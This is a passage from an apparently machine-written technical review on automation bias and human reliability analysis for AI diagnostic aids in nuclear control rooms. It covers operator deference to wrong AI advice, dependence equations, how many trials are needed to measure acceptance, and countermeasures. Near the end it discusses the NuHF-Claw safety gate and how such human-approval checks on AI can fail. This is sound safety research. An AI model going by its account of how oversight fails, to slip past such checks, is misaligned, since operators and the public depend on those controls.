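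The students showed no general preference for the computer. They followed it in about 68% of their choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only about 31% when the gauges indicated one. They tended to favour whichever source pointed to action, especially if waiting could release radioactivity. There was also no overall preference for the computer in two similar scenarios, about an aircraft and a car. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not check other information.

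If she is right, a procedure that makes an operator read the gauge should prevent many of these errors. The eye-tracking result supports her, but the nursing study suggests that looking may not be enough. The results probably differ because Skitka's scenarios told students what the gauges meant, while the nurses had to interpret a chart themselves, as operators often must.

The preference for action may not protect a crew either. In the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. Feed and bleed also has serious drawbacks, so a crew may readily accept an aid's advice to delay it.

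### Two-person crews and individuals

A second person could double the chance that someone notices a problem, or could lead each person to assume that the other is watching. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) presents the results, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

Pairs of students did the same simplified flying task, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. One student, the pilot, used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

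The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference, nor did telling students that they must check. Students who had learned about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but missed as many unannounced events.

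A second person may still have helped somewhat. Given the number of participants and how much their scores varied, pairs could have made about a third fewer omission errors, or a fifth fewer commission errors, without the difference reaching statistical significance. But the experiment rules out the much larger benefit that independent checking would bring. If a pair missed an event only when both members independently missed it, the overall average would imply that individuals missed about 43% of the events and pairs about 19%. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a gap that large.

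This is evidence of dependence, in the HRA sense, between two people who use the same aid. Both students took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was happening, so they tended to miss the same events. THERP usually assumes that a checker misses about one slip in ten, which would be far too optimistic here.

A control-room crew should have an advantage over these pairs because its members have trained together, they don't have to solve multiplication problems, and the shift technical advisor checks the plant separately. The finding applies best to two operators watching the same aid's screen, and least to a colleague reading different instruments for a different purpose. Skitka reports that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

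### Personal accountability

In the first student experiment, participants who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This suggests that a simple remedy is to hold people accountable for the result.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots using automation in a simulator. Some pilots faced extra demands to account for their performance, but these demands made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in.

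Stein writes that this inner sense of accountability "reduced" both kinds of error, but the pilots' results do not show that. The researchers did not manipulate the feeling, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Results with other participants are mixed. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In their own experiment, participants chose job applicants with an AI's help. A warning about possible system errors led them to check more, but a reminder that they were responsible for the decision did not.

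The pilots are the closest match for licensed operators, who already risk their careers if they make a serious error. Making operators formally accountable for the aid's mistakes too would probably change little.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. An operator might sincerely report that a gauge had confirmed the aid's diagnosis when it had not. Interviews and event reports could therefore lead HRA analysts to overestimate how often crews check an aid. Asking operators beforehand is not reliable either. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator.

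### What would reduce the effect in a control room

Crews often have more time than the people in these experiments. In Skitka's flying task, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, whereas a crew that has lost all feedwater may have tens of minutes to respond. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found that automation bias is more common under time pressure. However, the clinicians in the 13-state study deferred to the AI even without the usual time pressure of a clinic, so more time alone is not enough to prevent deference.

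More time helps a crew if something prompts them to recheck their diagnosis, as a plant's instruments often do after a wrong action. The nurses and radiologists got no such prompt. Feedback from the instruments should therefore reduce the number of wrong diagnoses that last long enough to cause damage, but not necessarily the number that crews accept at first.

Written procedures should help too. An emergency procedure requires particular readings before the crew moves on, whereas a radiologist can accept a suggestion without recording any evidence. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the instruction to check worked with students, so a step that only tells operators to confirm the aid's diagnosis may not help much. A step that requires operators to enter the radiation level in each steam line is more promising because someone has to find the number. If the aid fills in the number, the crew loses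 most of that protection.

Operators also have far more relevant knowledge than students, and the two imaging studies suggest that they would therefore accept a smaller share of wrong advice, perhaps much smaller. But an experienced radiologist has read thousands of real mammograms, while an operator may only ever encounter a tube rupture in a simulator. Operators may therefore be like the very experienced radiologists when handling routine faults, but closer to the moderately experienced group when handling rare accidents.

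### What would make it worse

The supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main set, and Skitka's aid failed in 12% of events. A plant would be unlikely to keep an aid that failed so often. If people check an aid less the more reliable it is, plant operators may accept a larger share of its errors than the experiments suggest. They could still accept far fewer errors in total, because the aid would make fewer.

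In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. An accurate aid can therefore do more good than harm in real use, even if radiologists sometimes follow its mistakes. But a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, proved much weaker when outsiders tested it, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An aid trained on simulated accidents could likewise perform worse in a real one.

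Independent indications may protect operators less than they seem to. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant that the aid was wrong. Operators know that instruments fail, so if one gauge contradicts the aid, they can assume that the gauge is faulty, and sometimes they will be right. Several gauges that work on different principles would be harder to dismiss, but the crew would have to compare them during a flood of alarms.

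Long use of AI may also weaken expertise. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, operators who let an aid do most of their diagnosis could gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

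## Calculating the error probability when an operator and an AI check each other

In Skitka's flying experiment, two students watching the same aid missed about as many events as one student alone. HRA methods have rules for estimating such dependence between checkers, but the rules were written for people and need some adaptation before they apply to an operator and an AI.

### THERP's five levels

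THERP considers two tasks in a row. Let p be the chance of failing the second task if the first has no influence on it. If someone fails the first task, the chance of failing the second depends on the level of dependence the analyst chooses.

| Dependence | Chance of the second failure | If p = 0.04 | If p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
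| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.177 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any dependence, the chosen level soon matters more than p. One checker may err once in 1,000 checks and another 40 times in 1,000, but at high dependence the two are almost equally likely to miss the error.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one. Written with d for the degree of dependence, it is:

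chance of the second failure = d + (1 − d) × p

In a share d of cases, the second failure is certain once the first occurs, and in the rest the two are independent. The five levels correspond to d values of 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. According to Yang and Park, the THERP handbook documents no technical basis for these percentages and recommends revising them when data become available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

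Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate d from an experiment in which students started up a simulated reactor. If c is the share of people who fail the second task among those who failed the first, then:

d = (c − p)/(1 − p)

Yang and Park estimated dependence at 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. These estimates suggest much stronger dependence than THERP's low and moderate levels, but each rests on only one or two students who failed both actions. They also set p at 0.001, SPAR-H's base value for an action, although the students failed the first action of these pairs in 6–33% of runs. If students would fail the second action 13% of the time anyway, the lowest estimate falls from 20% to 8%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding data.

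### SPAR-H's questions about the crew

SPAR-H uses the same equations but includes a worksheet for choosing the level of dependence. The analyst records whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and in the same location, and whether new cues appear between them. Dependence is complete if the same crew performs both tasks in quick succession in one place, and low if a different crew performs the second task much later.

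These questions are reasonable substitutes for what the analyst really wants to know about people, which is whether a mistaken idea will carry over from one task to the next. They work poorly for an AI aid:

- **Crew.** An aid that counts as part of the same crew is completely dependent when it works beside the operator, so the operator never catches its errors. If it counts as a different crew, dependence is only moderate, and an operator with a p of 0.04 misses 18% of them. The worksheet has no rule for deciding which is right.
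- **Time.** People forget, rest and reconsider, so a gap between tasks helps. A fixed program that misreads a pattern of alarms today will misread it next month.
- **Location.** The software may run on a server in another building, but that does not make it independent if it reads the same instruments as the operator.
- **Cues.** The aid's message is itself a new cue. In some rows of the worksheet, new cues lower the level of dependence, even though this one could come from the same faulty sensor that misled the operator.

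*Report 5*, an undated summary on a personal website, points out a further gap. SPAR-H deals with two events, but an AI aid can create a chain of three: an earlier human action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response. For example, an operator might type in a wrong reading, receive a diagnosis based on it and take the diagnosis as confirmation.

### What would make an operator and an AI fail together

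A more useful approach starts from the causes of failure. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish failures that share a cause, such as a confusing procedure or a bad indication, from failures that worsen the conditions for the next task, for instance by using up time or adding stress. When two tasks share a possible cause of failure, failure on the first is evidence that the cause is present, so the analyst raises the probability of failure on the second.

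An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be when the operator and the AI share a sensor. The sensor is faulty in 2% of events. The AI misdiagnoses the event whenever the sensor is faulty and 3% of the time otherwise, so it is wrong in about 5% of all events. An operator working without the AI is wrong half the time when the sensor is faulty and 3% of the time otherwise, or in about 4% of all events.

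When the AI is wrong, the chance that the sensor is faulty rises from 2% to about 40%. The chance that the operator is wrong too is then:

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.03 ≈ 0.22

When the AI is wrong, the operator's error rate is more than five times its usual level, even though the operator has not seen the AI's answer. This falls between moderate and high dependence in THERP. Testing the two separately would give the correct average error rates, 5% for the AI and 4% for the operator, but would not show that they tend to err on the same cases.

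Training could have a similar effect if engineers train an aid on the same simulator that the operators practise on, because both may learn the simulator's mistakes about how the plant behaves. Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, say that dependence often stems from such shared design or organisational factors, but that researchers have done little work on them.

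Another cause is the way the AI frames the problem. Stein argues that reviewers of safety documents gradually change how they review if they routinely see an AI's output before forming their own judgement, and that they have difficulty noticing the change. An operator who sees a list of three possible faults may choose carefully among them without considering a fourth. The alarm filters that Bye places between the plant and the operator's screen could strengthen this effect, because they can remove the evidence against a wrong diagnosis.

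Finally, the operator may have a habit of accepting the aid's answers. This needs no faulty sensor or misleading list. Suppose that the operator accepts the answer without checking on 30% of occasions and otherwise judges independently, with the faulty sensor still in the background. The chance of going along with a wrong answer becomes:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.22 ≈ 0.45

The habit and the shared sensor both add to dependence. Engineers can find shared sensors on a wiring diagram, but measuring the habit requires an experiment with people.

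### The NRC's newer guidance

The NRC has moved in the same direction for human errors. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask analysts to explain how one failure changes the circumstances of the next. The guidance accompanies IDHEAS-ECA, but analysts can use the guidance's quicker screening step with other methods. It is mainly for NRC staff and does not bind plants. The agency requested public comment on it in November 2025 (NRC, *Research Information Letter Report*, 2025), with a deadline of 26 January 2026 according to the docket sheet for Joshi (2026), *Comment on Research Information Letter Report*.

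The analyst first checks for complete dependence, which applies if both tasks use the same procedure, a flaw in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has an opportunity to recover in between. Otherwise, the analyst looks for five relationships between the tasks. If there are none, the failures are independent. Each relationship that exists can add one or more screening values, unless the analyst has a reason to discount them. The table shows the highest value for each relationship and how it might apply if the first failure were wrong advice from an AI.

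| Relationship | Highest screening value | Possible meaning for an AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Same function or system | 0.3 | The aid and the operator diagnose the same fault |
| Close in time | 0.1, or 1 if too little time remains | Following wrong advice uses up time |
| Same personnel | 0.3 | Unclear, because the aid is not a person |
| Same location | 0.02 | Little, because heat, smoke and noise do not affect the aid's answer |
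| Same procedure | 0.35 | The aid and the operator both follow a misleading step |

The analyst combines these values with the second task's own HEP, P:

dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − P) × (1 − first value) × (1 − second value) × …

Take the feed-and-bleed action, with its HEP of 0.02. Suppose that an earlier failure has left the crew with a wrong picture of the plant (0.3), and that they have between two and three times as long as they need (0.01). The HEP becomes:

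1 − 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 0.32

With a single screening value, this formula is THERP's with that value in place of d. Even the lowest value for a wrong or biased picture of the plant, 0.05, equals THERP's value for low dependence. The improvement is that an analyst has to record the reasons for the number, for example that the crew might misunderstand the plant, and can discount the value if the shift technical advisor would have reason to question the crew.

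Kichline and colleagues define dependence only between two human failures. An aid's wrong diagnosis is not a human failure, so an analyst who follows the guidance literally would never start the analysis. An analyst who treats the wrong diagnosis as a human failure must then decide whether the aid and the crew count as the same personnel. The guidance covers groupthink under that question, using the Three Mile Island crew as its example. A crew that adopts an aid's mistaken idea is in much the same position, but an analyst who answers that the aid is not the same personnel will leave groupthink out.

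The analyst could still take a value of 0.3 from the first row of the table, which covers a wrong understanding of the plant. An operator with a 4% error rate would then have about a 33% chance of repeating the AI's error. The NRC derived the 0.3 from how unfamiliar situations and mistaken ideas affect people, so it is a placeholder until somebody measures the effect of wrong advice.

The guidance also reflects the general HRA rule that a success does not lower the HEP of a later action, although a relevant success can break the link between two failures. This rule is cautious when both actions are human. But an AI aid is useful because its correct answers make the operator less likely to err, and the rule would leave out that benefit.

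### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. An AI aid suggests a diagnosis, and an operator decides whether to accept it. The AI is wrong 5% of the time. The operator errs 4% of the time without the aid and 0.5% of the time when the AI is right. If a is the chance that the operator accepts a wrong diagnosis, then:

total error = 0.05 × a + 0.95 × 0.005

The second term is about 0.5% whatever the value of a. For simplicity, the formula assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis always finds the right one.

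| Assumption about the operator and the AI | a | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| Low dependence | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| Moderate dependence | 0.18 | 1.4% |
| Shared sensor, as calculated above | 0.22 | 1.6% |
| IDHEAS-DEP screening value of 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.1% |
| Shared sensor and a habit of accepting | 0.45 | 2.7% |
| High dependence | 0.52 | 3.1% |
| Complete dependence | 1 | 5.5% |
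| No aid | – | 4.0% |

The same aid could cut the operator's errors by more than four-fifths or increase them by more than a third. With all other SPAR-H answers unchanged, the calculated error probability is 1.4% if the analyst treats the aid as a separate crew and 5.5% if the analyst treats it as part of the same crew.

The aid does more good than harm as long as a is below about 0.70. Skitka's students, who followed about two-thirds of wrong instructions, would have been just under this limit, while the least experienced radiologists, who misread about 80% of mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, would have been over it. The limit depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the limit would fall to about 0.36. If the AI were wrong less than 3.5% of the time, it would help even an operator who accepted all its suggestions.

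These rates must apply to the accident being studied. An aid that is wrong in 5% of all events might be wrong in 40% of tube ruptures that coincide with a failed instrument. At high dependence, the total error probability in those accidents would be about 21%. A PRA deals largely with such rare combinations, so an average over mostly routine events could make the aid look much safer than it is.

In the same example, if the analyst gives no credit for success, the operator's error rate when the AI is right stays at 4% instead of falling to 0.5%, and the total is 3.8% plus 0.05 × a. This total is 4% if the operator and the AI are independent and higher with any dependence, so no aid could appear to reduce errors. Cheng and colleagues allow a success to lower the next HEP. In their case study of operators opening steam relief valves by hand, the HEP for operating the valves fell once the crew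 had followed the right procedure.

### When the AI checks the operator

The operator can also diagnose the fault first, with the AI raising an alert if its own diagnosis differs. An error then goes uncorrected if the AI makes the same mistake or the operator ignores a correct alert. A false alert can also lead the operator to abandon a correct diagnosis.

This example keeps the same error rates and assumes that the operator ignores 10% of correct alerts and acts on 10% of false ones. If the two are independent, about 0.6% of events end in an uncorrected operator error and about 0.5% in an error caused by a false alert, for a total of 1.1%. An analyst who treated the AI only as a recovery factor, as THERP treats a human checker, would count only the 0.6%.

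With the faulty sensor from the earlier example, the AI repeats 28% of the operator's errors instead of 5%, and the total error probability rises to about 1.8%. Asking the operator to decide first removes the AI's influence on the initial diagnosis, but a faulty sensor that they both depend on can still mislead them both.

### How many trials it takes

A plant can measure a only by giving people wrong advice. The calculation is the same as for testing an aid's accuracy on simulated accidents. If nobody accepts the wrong advice in n trials, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the acceptance rate is below a once (1 − a)ⁿ drops to 5%, which takes roughly 3/a trials.

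| To show that a is below | Wrong-advice trials, with none accepted | Scenarios in total, if the AI is wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 580 |
| 0.01 | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 60,000 |

The last column matters because operators would learn to distrust the aid if it gave too many wrong answers. Suppose a plant has six crews and each practises 20 scenarios a year with the aid, one of them with wrong advice. The plant would need about five years to collect 29 trials with wrong advice and 500 years to collect 3,000.

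Operators who accepted only 5% of wrong advice would still have only a 23% chance of getting through all 29 trials without accepting any. Researchers who allow for one acceptance need 46 trials to show that a is below 0.1.

Trials with the same crew also tell researchers less than trials with different crews, because a crew that accepts one wrong diagnosis is more likely to accept another. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

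effective trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per crew − 1) × correlation)

Ten crews with three trials each provide 30 trials. If the correlation between trials of the same crew is 0.3, these give only as much information as about 19 independent trials, and observing no acceptances would show that a is below about 0.15.

A plant may not need such precision. In the worked example, lowering a from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the total error only from 0.53% to 0.48%, because most of the total comes from errors that operators make with correct advice. To show that the aid is better than none, researchers need only establish that a is below 0.70. They could do so with 20 trials, even if operators accepted the wrong advice in ten.

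The case is very different if a plant relies on the operator to make an unreliable AI safe enough for process control. Reducing the AI's 5% error rate to the one in a million that Bye mentions would require *a* = 0.00002. Showing that *a* is this low would take about 150,000 trials, which is too many for a practical experiment.

### Where the trials could come from

HRA was short of data long before it had to deal with AI. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) report in *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* that many plants and regulators still use THERP's figures from the 1980s, which came from outside the nuclear industry. The two main efforts to replace them, the NRC's SACADA database and South Korea's HuREX, collect data on operators in full-scale simulators.

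These databases could supply the error rate of operators without an aid, which is 4% in the worked example. The NRC has already matched SACADA's categories to those of IDHEAS-G. But records of crews without an aid can't be used to estimate *a*. That would require new fields for what the aid recommended, whether the recommendation was right, when the operators saw it and what they did.

*Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) found that studies of these control rooms rarely discussed how well the automation performed or how far operators trusted it. Kim, Kim and colleagues, who are developing a new human reliability analysis method for South Korea's computer-based control rooms, now include trust and reliance in their list of issues. Skogstad et al. find it difficult to include AI in methods that rely on standard values, and nobody has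 established such a value for accepting wrong advice.

The Halden laboratory could run the right experiment, but licensed crews are scarce, so it could more easily determine whether *a* is nearer 0.1 or 0.6 than show that *a* is below 0.01.

Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP programme supplements full-scale studies with cheaper data from students on simplified simulators. In one of its experiments, Yang and colleagues had 16 nuclear engineering students operate Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that runs on a laptop. Each student worked through four scenarios in each of four sessions, held about two weeks apart.

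| | First session | Fourth session | Professional operators, earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 2.4% | 0.67% | 0.59% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 28.9 | 33.6 | 20.2 |

By the fourth session, the students made almost as few errors as the operators. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference from the second session on, but this is weak evidence that the two groups were equal, since the students' error rate in the second session was still twice the operators'. The students also rated their own awareness much higher than the operators rated theirs, which the researchers think may be overconfidence.

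The experiment shows that students can learn to follow simple procedures accurately after a few hours' practice. It had no AI aid, however, and recognising a wrong diagnosis takes knowledge that following a procedure does not. Students may therefore be more useful for comparing designs than for measuring absolute error rates. A study with several hundred students could show whether one screen design leads to twice as many accepted errors as another, and a smaller study with licensed crews could establish the actual rate for one design. This would only work if design affected students and operators in roughly the same way, which researchers would have to check.

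Reports of real events involve real operators, but mostly record cases in which something went wrong. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 events at Chinese plants and found problems with the control-room interface in more than four in ten. They warn that the reports may miss difficulties that operators resolved themselves. When an operator rejects wrong advice, there is usually no event to report, so event reports could show that operators sometimes accept wrong advice, but not how often. A log of everything the aid recommended would fill that gap for routine faults, if engineers later established which recommendations were wrong.

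Computer models of operators do not avoid the problem either. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Reliability Analysis* describes HUNTER, a program that runs a virtual operator through scenarios to produce human error probabilities. It could run 60,000 scenarios with little effort, but a programmer would first have to specify how readily the virtual operator accepts wrong advice, and the results would reflect that assumption.

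### What a model update changes

After an update, engineers can measure the AI's new error rate without operators. Measuring the acceptance rate again takes much more work, but the old measurement may stay valid longer because operators' habits change gradually.

The old trials with operators remain informative if the new model makes similar mistakes and presents them in a similar way. They are much less informative if, for instance, the old model's output named only the fault and the new model's output includes fluent paragraphs justifying the diagnosis.

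An analyst could give the old trials partial weight. If 29 old trials without an acceptance each count as half a trial, the plant needs 15 new ones to regain the same level of confidence. Choosing the weight takes judgement, but engineers can base it on a comparison of the two models' wrong answers in the same scenarios.

Operators could also come to accept more of the AI's wrong diagnoses because the new model is better. Suppose an update reduces the AI's error rate from 5% to 1%, and operators, who now rarely see a mistake, accept 90% of wrong diagnoses instead of 52%. The total error probability still falls, from 3.1% to 1.4%, but an analyst who kept the old acceptance rate would have predicted 1.0%. This is a reason to test people and AI together and, as Ohio State University reports, to include good, mediocre and poor AI performance in the tests.

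If a plant has no usable trials, the analyst can assume that operators accept everything (a = 1). The aid in the worked example would then have to be wrong less than 3.5% of the time to be better than no aid. Engineers could show this if the AI, tested alone, made no mistakes on 85 representative accidents. They would still have to measure how often operators err when the AI is right, but those trials are easy to collect because nobody has to mislead a crew.

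## Measures against over-reliance and how regulators review them

A plant that adopts an AI aid can try to reduce the share of the aid's wrong answers that operators accept. Designers, researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to do this, but few trials have taken place in control rooms.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's diagnosis can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Software could prevent this by hiding the diagnosis until the operator has entered their own.

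In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order with mock court cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm the rating or change it to high, medium or low. The AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the rating, and the other half afterwards. The table shows how many were right in the last case.

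| | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. People who judged first did much better on their own, but lost most of that advantage once they saw the wrong rating.

Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the AI's answer, while more than 40% of each group moved to "medium". That counted as an error in the experiment, where participants had no further evidence to consult. In a control room, such doubt could be useful because an operator who is torn between two diagnoses can read another gauge.

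The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with more clear-cut evidence, and the AI was wrong in three. Participants who judged a case before seeing the AI's rating again made better judgments of their own. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, for example, these participants rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 among those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But when they confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, only 31% were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the other group.

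Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with more favourable results. Buçinca and colleagues asked people which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. Those who chose before seeing an AI's wrong answer did better and followed that answer less often, though some still followed it. Green and Chen asked people to estimate whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave a final answer.

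The earlier calculation, in which the operator diagnoses first and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees, assumed that 10% of false alerts lead the operator to abandon a correct diagnosis. In the first experiment from Spain, the number of people with the right answer fell from 49 to 32, so at least 35% of those who had been right gave up their answer. Replacing 10% with 35% raises the total error probability from 1.1% to 2.3%, which is still lower than the 4% for an operator without an aid.

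Judging first also takes time and delays good advice. A crew with half an hour can write down a diagnosis first, but one minute may be too short. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should give a second opinion on a person's judgment, and that somebody else should settle any disagreement. In a US control room, the shift technical advisor could settle it, but only if the advisor had not been watching the aid's screen too.

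### Training on the aid's failures

Operators who have checked an aid hundreds of times without finding an error may stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Warning them that the aid can fail does little to counter that experience. Training on failures is meant to change the experience by letting operators follow wrong advice in a simulator and see the consequences.

Stein reports, from a review of earlier research, that aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them. Even then, some bias remains. In Skitka's flying experiment, teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors.

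Stein also describes accidents in Iraq in 2003, when operators of US Patriot missiles fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 because the system had wrongly classified them as threats, killing three people. A later analysis partly blamed training that had put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications. The accidents show that trained professionals can accept a wrong classification, but they don't show how many lives better training would have saved.

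A blank screen is the easiest AI failure to simulate in training, but it only prepares crews to work without the aid. To practise catching a wrong diagnosis, operators need plausible examples. The best source is probably the aid's mistakes in testing, which engineers would have to collect again after each major update. Frequent simulated failures would also teach operators to distrust the aid, so instructors should count the correct advice that trainees reject as well as the wrong advice they accept.

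US airports use a related method to keep baggage screeners alert to rare events. They regularly mix practice trials in with real bags, according to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A plant could not safely do this with live advice, because an operator might act on a deliberately false diagnosis before anyone corrected it.

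### Showing uncertainty

If an aid displays a confidence level with its advice, operators can reserve their checking for the doubtful cases. The evidence for this is weak. In the transparency experiments, people made better use of advice when they could see reasons for it, but a study of displayed confidence found no benefit.

People may also adjust how much they rely on an aid when they know its overall error rate. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They then saw a computer's predictions and learned that it was right 68% of the time, but changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Knowing the error rate may have made them cautious, but they had also made their own predictions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two measures.

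By contrast, prison officials in Catalonia disagree with only 3.2% of the ratings from RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk reoffend, a figure the officials probably do not know. This looks like over-reliance, but the 3.2% covers all the program's ratings, and its low-risk ratings may be much more accurate.

Flagging an aid's doubtful answers can also make operators trust its unflagged answers more. Suppose that an aid is wrong in 5% of its diagnoses and operators accept 52% of those errors, so that 2.6% of all diagnoses are wrong and accepted. Engineers then add a flag for low confidence, and operators accept 10% of the flagged errors but 80% of the unflagged ones. If the flag catches three-fifths of the errors, the share of diagnoses that are wrong and accepted falls to 1.9%. If it catches one-fifth, the share rises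 to 3.3%, and the plant would have been safer without the flag. Engineers should therefore measure how many of the aid's errors come with high confidence before they add a flag.

Stein wants an aid to show its assumptions and how much its conclusion depends on particular inputs. This could help more than a confidence percentage. An operator who reads that the diagnosis would change if one flow meter were wrong knows which instrument to check. However, such a message takes longer to read, which matters when several alarms need attention at once.

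### Practising without the aid

Regular practice without the aid is meant to preserve the skills operators need to notice its mistakes or to manage if it stops working. In one version, which Dickerson and colleagues call intermittent manual control, operators take over an automated task for a while. In another, operators train on a replica of their system, as they do at the US Missile Defense Agency, where they may never have to use the real controls.

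Both examples concern operating equipment, and neither includes a measurement of how much skill the practice preserves. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making (2026)*, a master's thesis about energy control rooms, also identifies skill loss as a risk that organisations must manage, but it is based on only three interviews.

If an aid lowers the crew's error rate from 4% to 1.4%, switching it off for one in ten real faults raises the average to about 1.7%. Working without the aid in a simulator avoids that risk but takes up training time. In either case, the plant has to maintain its conventional displays and written procedures.

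A plant would probably need both practice without the aid and training on the aid's failures, because they teach different skills. An operator who can diagnose a tube rupture alone may still defer to the aid when it confidently indicates a different fault, as many radiologists deferred to theirs.

### An AI that monitors the operator

Instead of relying on operators to notice when they are overloaded, a computer could estimate their state and limit what the AI does. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe a system of this kind for digital control rooms, where operators work through layers of screens instead of fixed panels. It has five steps:

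1. A neural network reads data from the plant and identifies the event.
2. A second program finds the procedure and works out which screens and buttons the operator will need.
3. A "cognitive twin", a computer model of human attention and memory, simulates the operator carrying out those steps and estimates how long they will take.
4. A language model assesses the PSFs from IDHEAS-ECA and estimates the chance of a mental error. This takes up to 150 seconds.
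5. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. If it is high, the system can only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and a person has to approve them.

The gate prevents the AI from acting alone when an error is likely. But it then depends on approval from an operator the system has just rated as overloaded or prone to error, who may be least able to check the suggestion. The gate also relies on the neural network's identification of the event. If the network misidentifies the event, the system may produce a precise risk estimate for the wrong procedure.

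The validation was small: the paper first reports about three hours of data from three graduate students, each working for 20 to 40 minutes on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. Three students could have produced at most two hours, and a later passage mentions six participants, which would fit the three hours better. The students followed a shutdown procedure and received a bonus for working fast. They also marked each step on a card before and after doing it, which eliminated omission errors.

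Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the students' mouse movements and that workload questionnaires supported the model's estimates. This is some evidence that the twin can predict how long a routine task takes. In the validation, they did not compare operators with and without the system or include any deliberately wrong recommendations. They state in the abstract that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but they describe no case of this in the results.

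NuHF-Claw also does not yet observe the operator directly. It estimates workload from the task and a model of a typical person, so it would not detect that a particular operator had slept badly. Xiao and colleagues plan to add eye-tracking and brain measurements, model whole crews, and run long trials with active control-room crews.

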